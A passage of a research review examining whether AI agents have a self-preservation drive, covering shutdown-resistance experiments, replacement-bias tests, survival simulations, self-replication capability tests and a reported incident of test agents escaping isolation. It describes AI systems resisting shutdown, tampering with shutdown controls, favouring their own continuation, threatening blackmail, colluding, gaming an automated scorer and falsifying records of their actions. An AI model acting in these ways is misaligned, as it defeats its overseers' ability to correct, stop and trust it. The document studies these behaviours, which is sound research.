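| Instrumental reason | Stops | Continues if the goal is the same | Continues unless training alters the goal | Continues unless training alters the goal |
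| Imitation of human text | Continues if the situation still resembles the text | May vary with the wording or the agent's role | May fade if training includes similar situations | Weakens |
| Selection among models | Depends on what the chosen model learned | Depends on what the chosen model learned | May change which models developers keep next | May change which variants they can choose from |

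Unlike the other sources, selection explains why developers or users kept a particular model, not how that model produces its behaviour. A selected model may avoid shutdown out of habit, by imitation or for an instrumental reason.

The changes are also hard to make one at a time. Telling an agent that its task has been cancelled alters both its instructions and, probably, its goal. The sources of persistence can also combine. A reward for finishing tasks might give an agent the goal of finishing them, and so an instrumental reason to keep running even after the reward had changed. An agent with a self-preservation drive should keep avoiding shutdown when it has new goals and instructions, and in tasks that have little in common with its training.

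## Tests of self-preservation in trained and evolved AI agents

Researchers who test commercial AI models usually can't retrain them, but they can change an agent's instructions or task and see whether it still resists shutdown. The best-known experiments of this kind interrupt an agent while it is solving maths problems.

### Shutdown in the middle of a task

Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, described the original experiment in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025). The agent had to solve a series of problems, fetching each one with the same command. Partway through, a message warned it that using the command again would shut it down. Palisade counted the agent as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. In a later version of the study, which covered thirteen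 models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs (Thorstad, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, 2026).

These agents also had an unfinished task, and their instructions didn't specify whether the task or the shutdown mattered more. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested whether this ambiguity explained the resistance. They built their own version of the environment and ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in it 1,000 times under each of several conditions. They counted a run as compliant only if the agent's next action was to issue the command that would shut it down, so saving its work first counted as a failure.

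| What the agent was told | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
| Solve the problems (no advance mention of shutdown) | 7% |
| A shutdown message may appear, and you must comply | 84% |
| Complying with shutdown takes precedence over everything else | 100% |
| The same, and you will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Solve the problems (the shutdown request comes only after the answers are in) | 100% |

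OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their runs under each of the last three conditions.

The final row is the strongest evidence against a self-preservation drive. The agent received the original instructions, under which it had complied immediately in only 7 percent of runs, but this time it had nothing left to finish. An agent that valued staying on for its own sake would have had just as much reason to resist.

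Rajamanoharan and Nanda added the threat of being wiped only to instructions that already produced full compliance, so it is a weaker test than it looks. A mild preference for survival is more likely to show up when the agent is conflicted, as it seems to have been under the second set of instructions. They don't report adding the threat to that set, where compliance was 84 percent. A drop to 70 percent, for example, would have been some evidence of such a preference.

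Gemini's written reasoning suggests another reason for the resistance. It included the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in a third of the non-compliant runs under the original instructions and 89 percent of those with advance warning. An agent that interprets the message as a puzzle may bypass the shutdown to solve it.

Palisade's own attempts to clarify the instructions had mixed results. Thorstad reports that telling the models to comply reduced shutdown resistance to 2 percent in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but only to 72 percent in Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 2 percent of runs when the instructions put shutdown above any other instruction. Google DeepMind's researchers tried Palisade's wording in their own environment and found that it worked less well than the wording they had written.

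A member of the Palisade team later replied that Palisade had never attributed the resistance to a wish to survive, and agreed that it came largely from something like a drive to complete tasks. He added that there are so many possible prompts that somebody can always find one that removes a particular behaviour. A single prompt that removes resistance therefore proves little, and so does a single prompt that produces it, although he says Palisade found its first case on about the second attempt.

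The experiments support the view that the models resisted shutdown so they could finish their maths problems. A trained habit of finishing tasks would explain the results equally well, and telling the two explanations apart would require changing how the models are trained. The models that complied with clear instructions to allow shutdown probably don't have a self-preservation drive strong enough to override those instructions, but they could have a weaker one.

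In the comments on the Google DeepMind post, one reader objected that the worry had always been that models would resist shutdown for instrumental reasons. He suggested that the models may well have worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing their task but given more weight to an explicit order. If so, a clearer order outweighs the reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an order against every harmful act that a model might find useful. One of the researchers answered that a reason tied to one task differs from a general tendency to keep running, and that the experiment is evidence only of the task-specific reason. The researcher is right about what the experiment measured, but the reader is also right that an agent with such a reason in most of its tasks would be hard to switch off during most of them, even without a self-preservation drive.

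### Orders to stop in ordinary work

Few agents encounter a shutdown script during a maths test. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) instead used recordings of agents doing software work. Each test cut a recording short, inserted a message telling the agent to stop, and recorded how the model under test responded. The six messages included a plain order to stop, a warning that the budget was nearly spent, and news that somebody had cancelled the task. With seven models, 50 recordings from each of three collections, ten cut-off points and six messages, there were 63,000 tests.

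An agent may have a good reason to ignore such a message, since anyone who can put text in front of it can pretend to be its operator. Biyani and colleagues therefore gave the agents a way to check a digital signature on the request. With this check available, the agents failed to comply in 0.8 percent of tests on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of programming tasks, and 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2, a collection of command-line tasks. The rate was 1.4 percent on SWE-chat, which consists of real developers' sessions.

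They also ran a smaller set of tests without any means of checking, and hid unauthorised stop requests in files and other data that the agents read while working. The table gives the results for Terminal-Bench 2.

| Model | Did not comply, signature check available | Did not comply, no check | Stopped for a hidden, unauthorised request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
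| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

When Anthropic's Fable 5 could check the signature, it obeyed every authorised request on these tasks and stopped for only one unauthorised request. The "no check" column alone would have made it look fairly resistant to shutdown. Caution about strangers' orders explains this pattern better than a wish to keep running. The signature may not account for the whole effect, because the protocol also told the agents in advance that they had a trusted operator. A run with that announcement but no signature would show how much each contributed.

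Doubts about authority don't explain every failure. On SWE-chat, 60.8 percent of the non-compliant responses, or roughly 180 of 21,000 tests, came after the agent had checked the signature and found it genuine. Biyani and colleagues sorted the agents' stated reasons, and the most common one on SWE-chat, at 25.8 percent, was that the task came first. Kimi K3, for instance, verified a request and then postponed the shutdown because it had not yet submitted a finished repair. Stated reasons may not be the real ones, and about half of the non-compliant responses on SWE-bench gave no reason.

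Comparing compliance across the different messages is a better test because it doesn't rely on what the agents say. In all three collections, agents complied most often when told that the task had been cancelled. In 3,500 tests of each message on SWE-chat, they failed to comply with 0.3 percent of cancellations and 2.7 percent of plain orders to stop. Cancellation removes the reason to continue the task but not a reason to stay alive, so the difference favours an instrumental reason, or a habit of finishing work, over a self-preservation drive. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a cancellation notice also changes the agent's instructions.

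Agents may also behave well because they recognise signs of a test, as Ofria's Avida organisms did. Biyani and colleagues had two other language models estimate how likely each transcript was to be an evaluation. The SWE-chat tests scored 0.79 on average, close to the 0.81 the judges gave genuine work, while the two benchmarks scored 0.95 and 0.98. Non-compliance was nevertheless lower on SWE-chat than on Terminal-Bench 2. This is mildly reassuring, though the collections also differ in their tasks and software, and the judges may notice different things from the models under test.

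ShutdownMod tests only how an agent responds to a request it has already received. An agent that talked its operator out of ever sending one would score as perfectly compliant. The agents were also pursuing goals they had just been given, so the results don't show what an agent would do for a goal it had acquired in training.

### Shortcuts that help and shortcuts that don't

If an agent avoids shutdown for an instrumental reason, it should stop doing so when avoidance no longer helps. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tests for this change in seven simulated office tasks. In one, the agent has to complete some analyses before its machine shuts down. Each task has an official procedure and a shortcut, such as tampering with the shutdown controls or taking credits from another team's budget. Ten models did every task three times under each of eight conditions,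 for 1,680 runs in total.

The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1 percent. Two Gemini models took it in 57 of those runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The counts below are calculated from the percentages that Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues report for six of the conditions.

| Condition | Runs with the shortcut, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure works | 4 |
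| The same, with critical stakes | 4 |
| The same, with critical stakes and existential language | 3 |
| Shortcut forbidden, official procedure blocked | 37 |
| Shortcut permitted and useful | 17 |
| Shortcut permitted but useless | 1 |

In the last two rows, the agents had permission to take the shortcut, so obedience can't explain the difference. They rarely used it unless it helped with the task. Dramatic language made no noticeable difference, though it might have been expected to prompt agents to imitate fictional computers fighting for their lives. Blocking the official procedure had by far the largest effect, and agents that took a shortcut had usually tried the official procedure first.

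This is the clearest evidence so far that usefulness drives some of this behaviour, but much of it isn't self-preservation. The three tasks involving budget transfers, maintenance overrides and the closing machine produced 73 of the 86 cases. With ten models and three repetitions, each task had only 30 runs per condition, too few for a firm comparison of useful and useless ways of avoiding shutdown. A larger experiment on the shutdown tasks alone would provide the missing control.

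### Threats of replacement

Other experiments test how an agent makes decisions that affect its own future. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues, 2026), a model has to recommend either keeping an existing AI system or replacing it with one that scores slightly higher on average. It does this twice with the same scores. The first time, it is told that it is the existing system, and the second time, that it is the proposed replacement. The "self-preservation rate" is the share of scenarios in which it recommends whichever system it has been told it is.

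Migliarini and colleagues tested 23 models on 1,000 scenarios, and 13 of the models had bias rates above 40 percent. The rates ranged from 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7 percent for a version of Grok 4. Biased models typically cited the costs of switching when they played the role of the existing system and dismissed the same costs when they played its rival. The rates fell when the rival's advantage was larger, and they usually fell when models reasoned longer before answering. Qwen3-8B's rate, for instance, dropped from 85.6 to 41.6 percent.

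The role swap rules out honest caution about upgrades, since a cautious model would give the same advice in both roles. The models may still be advocating for whichever side they are given. A debater assigned to argue first for the old system and then for the new one would have a self-preservation rate of 100 percent with no stake in either. The models' roles are also assigned, by the prompt, and the same model plays the system facing replacement in one conversation and its replacement in the next. To separate self-preservation from advocacy, an experimenter could have the same models speak for one of two printers. If they favoured their assigned printer just as often, the bias would have little to do with continued existence.

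Threats can also lead a model to attempt blackmail. Thorstad recounts an Anthropic experiment in which Claude 4 had access to fictional emails revealing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. *Survive at All Costs* (2026) finds that models under a threat to their survival misbehave at a comparable rate when the experimenters remove hints about risky actions. The models can therefore think of such actions for themselves, but they may still be following a familiar plot about a machine under threat, because the scenario fits that plot even without the hints.

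Training can make a model argue for its own survival. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) describes models trained on example answers that treat the model's continued operation as worth preserving. In one example, a model asked "Are you alive?" answers that it is not alive biologically, but that a shutdown would lose accumulated context and unfinished work. The researchers then tested the trained models in 36 new scenarios about shutdown, replacement and similar threats, and another model scored each conversation from 1 to 10 for self-preserving reasoning or actions. One transcript that scored 8 contained clear arguments for staying on, but no refusal or deception.

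Models that people have trained to value their own survival have this disposition by design, and they would make useful controls for the other experiments. If a test gives the same result for one of these models and an ordinary model, it probably can't detect a self-preservation drive.

### Simulated worlds with scarce energy

Tierra's programs competed for memory, and some researchers have made language-model agents compete for energy. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple agents gather food on a grid. In the paper's version, which uses a 30-by-30 grid, an agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 when it finds an energy source, and dies when its energy runs out. At each step, a language model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and chooses the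 agent's action. The agent can, for example, share energy, kill a neighbour to take its energy, or use 150 units to produce a new agent.

The agents had no instructions to survive or reproduce. When energy was plentiful, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. In another experiment, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more available. Agents running on GPT-4o attacked in 83.3 percent of trials, while those running on Claude 3.5 Haiku never attacked and shared their energy in 83.3 percent of trials.

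In a further experiment, agents had instructions to collect treasure to the north. GPT-4o complied every time when the path was safe, but only 33.3 percent of the time when the path led through a poison zone that the prompt described as deadly. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time in both conditions.

The percentages for attacks and compliance are all multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per model and condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials, but in only one of six when Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence saying that the agent was a player in a simulation game. Even if the sentence had no effect, a gap at least that wide in either direction would arise by chance about 8 percent of the time.

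They interpret the drop as a sign that GPT-4o's aggression reflects genuine survival instincts rather than game-playing. It is at least as good evidence for imitation. The extra sentence changed neither the energy levels nor the consequences of running out, so it should not have weakened a drive to survive, whereas imitation may well vary with the wording. The prompts also contained plenty to imitate, including mentions of dying and killing, a list of each agent's descendants, and its age in "steps survived". One agent used similar language in its notes, writing about maintaining "colony viability".

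Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training text in which people reason about survival, which is compatible with imitation. They found that replacing "attack and kill" with milder phrases made little difference, but they kept the rest of the vocabulary. A stronger control would describe the same rules in neutral words, such as a counter that falls and a turn that ends. The poison experiment may also give agents an instrumental reason to turn back, because an agent that expects to die on the way may conclude that it can't deliver the treasure. Telling agents that the treasure counts even if they die afterwards would remove that reason.

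The simulation can't show selection for a survival instinct, even though its agents reproduce and die. All the agents in a given run share one model and one set of general instructions, and Masumori and Ikegami describe no altered trait that a child could inherit from its parent. Some agents leave more offspring than others, but the offspring run on the same model, so any inclination to survive was present from the start.

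The warriors in Digital Red Queen inherited changes to their code, but the language model that made the changes stayed the same throughout, whether or not the warriors survived.

To test whether selection produces survival behaviour in language-model agents, an experimenter could let each agent inherit a few lines of its parent's prompt, with occasional random changes. A line telling agents to save energy, for example, might spread because agents carrying it left more offspring. A parallel run should remove the same number of agents at random, to rule out chance. The experimenter could then give the surviving prompts to agents in an unrelated task. If those agents resisted being switched off, selection would have produced a broader disposition than saving energy. That disposition would still be in the prompt, so anyone could remove it by deleting the line.

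### Being able to replicate

Tierra's ancestor always copies itself because its code does nothing else, whereas an AI agent may be able to copy itself and never try. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether agents can do the tasks that self-replication would require. In December 2025, Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that these abilities were increasing fast. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, models' success rate on hour-long software tasks rose from under 5 percent in late 2023 to over 40 percent.

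Such tests don't measure an agent's inclination, since an agent that succeeds has done what it was told to do. According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), the same report found no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously.

The tests are also limited as a measure of ability. RepliBench, AISI's set of self-replication tests, checks the component tasks separately in a closed environment, often with simulated versions of outside services. According to AISI, a model that can't do all of these tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but a model that can might still fail at the whole job. If replication took five steps and an agent managed each 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would complete all five in about 33 percent of attempts. Its chances would improve if it could retry failed steps, but obstacles left out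 of the simulation would reduce them.

### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their intended limits and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts of their work. They reported their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

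The agents were taking a test of hacking skills, and many had tasks that were impossible because of an oversight. OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files over several days. Some took charge of large projects and assigned work to others. About 700 joined the attack. They also looked for ways to make the records of their actions misleading.

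METR judged that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, so that the agents could get a passing mark on tasks they couldn't complete. The agents' messages and reasoning were about the scorer. In the cases the investigators saw, when agents gave a reason for altering records, it was to deceive the scorer, not people. The agents kept going for days, recruited help and tried to hide what they had done, and someone who saw only this behaviour might well conclude that they were fighting for survival.

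Some agents also volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of a good score, and a number of them crashed or ended their own runs while gathering information for the rest. Recruiters often looked for agents with little of their budget left. One told an agent that it was giving up nothing because it had already lost any chance of a good score. The recruiter appealed to the agent's concern for its score and did not mention the end of its run.

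These sacrifices are evidence against each agent having a strong drive to keep its own run going. They don't rule out a drive to preserve the model, because ending a run didn't affect the model's weights, just as the death of one copy of MICE left its other copies in the game. Nothing in the incident suggests that the agents' helpfulness towards one another evolved there, although it may bring Hamilton's rule to mind. METR describes a general inclination to help "peers", which the agents presumably already had when the test began.

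Redwood Research attributes roughly 5 percent of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI calls another of the models involved "highly-persistent", which presumably means that it doesn't give up easily. This is different from persistence as continued existence. A model that spends days trying to pass an impossible test might stop if it ever passed, and a model may resist being switched off even if it gives up on hard problems.

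The behaviour in this case is therefore better explained by an instrumental reason, or by a habit that training had rewarded, than by a wish to survive. METR's evidence for the motive comes largely from what the agents wrote. To read it, the investigators relied heavily on AI tools that they describe as often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. Finding out would require earlier versions of the model and a comparison with agents whose training had never rewarded them for getting past a scorer.
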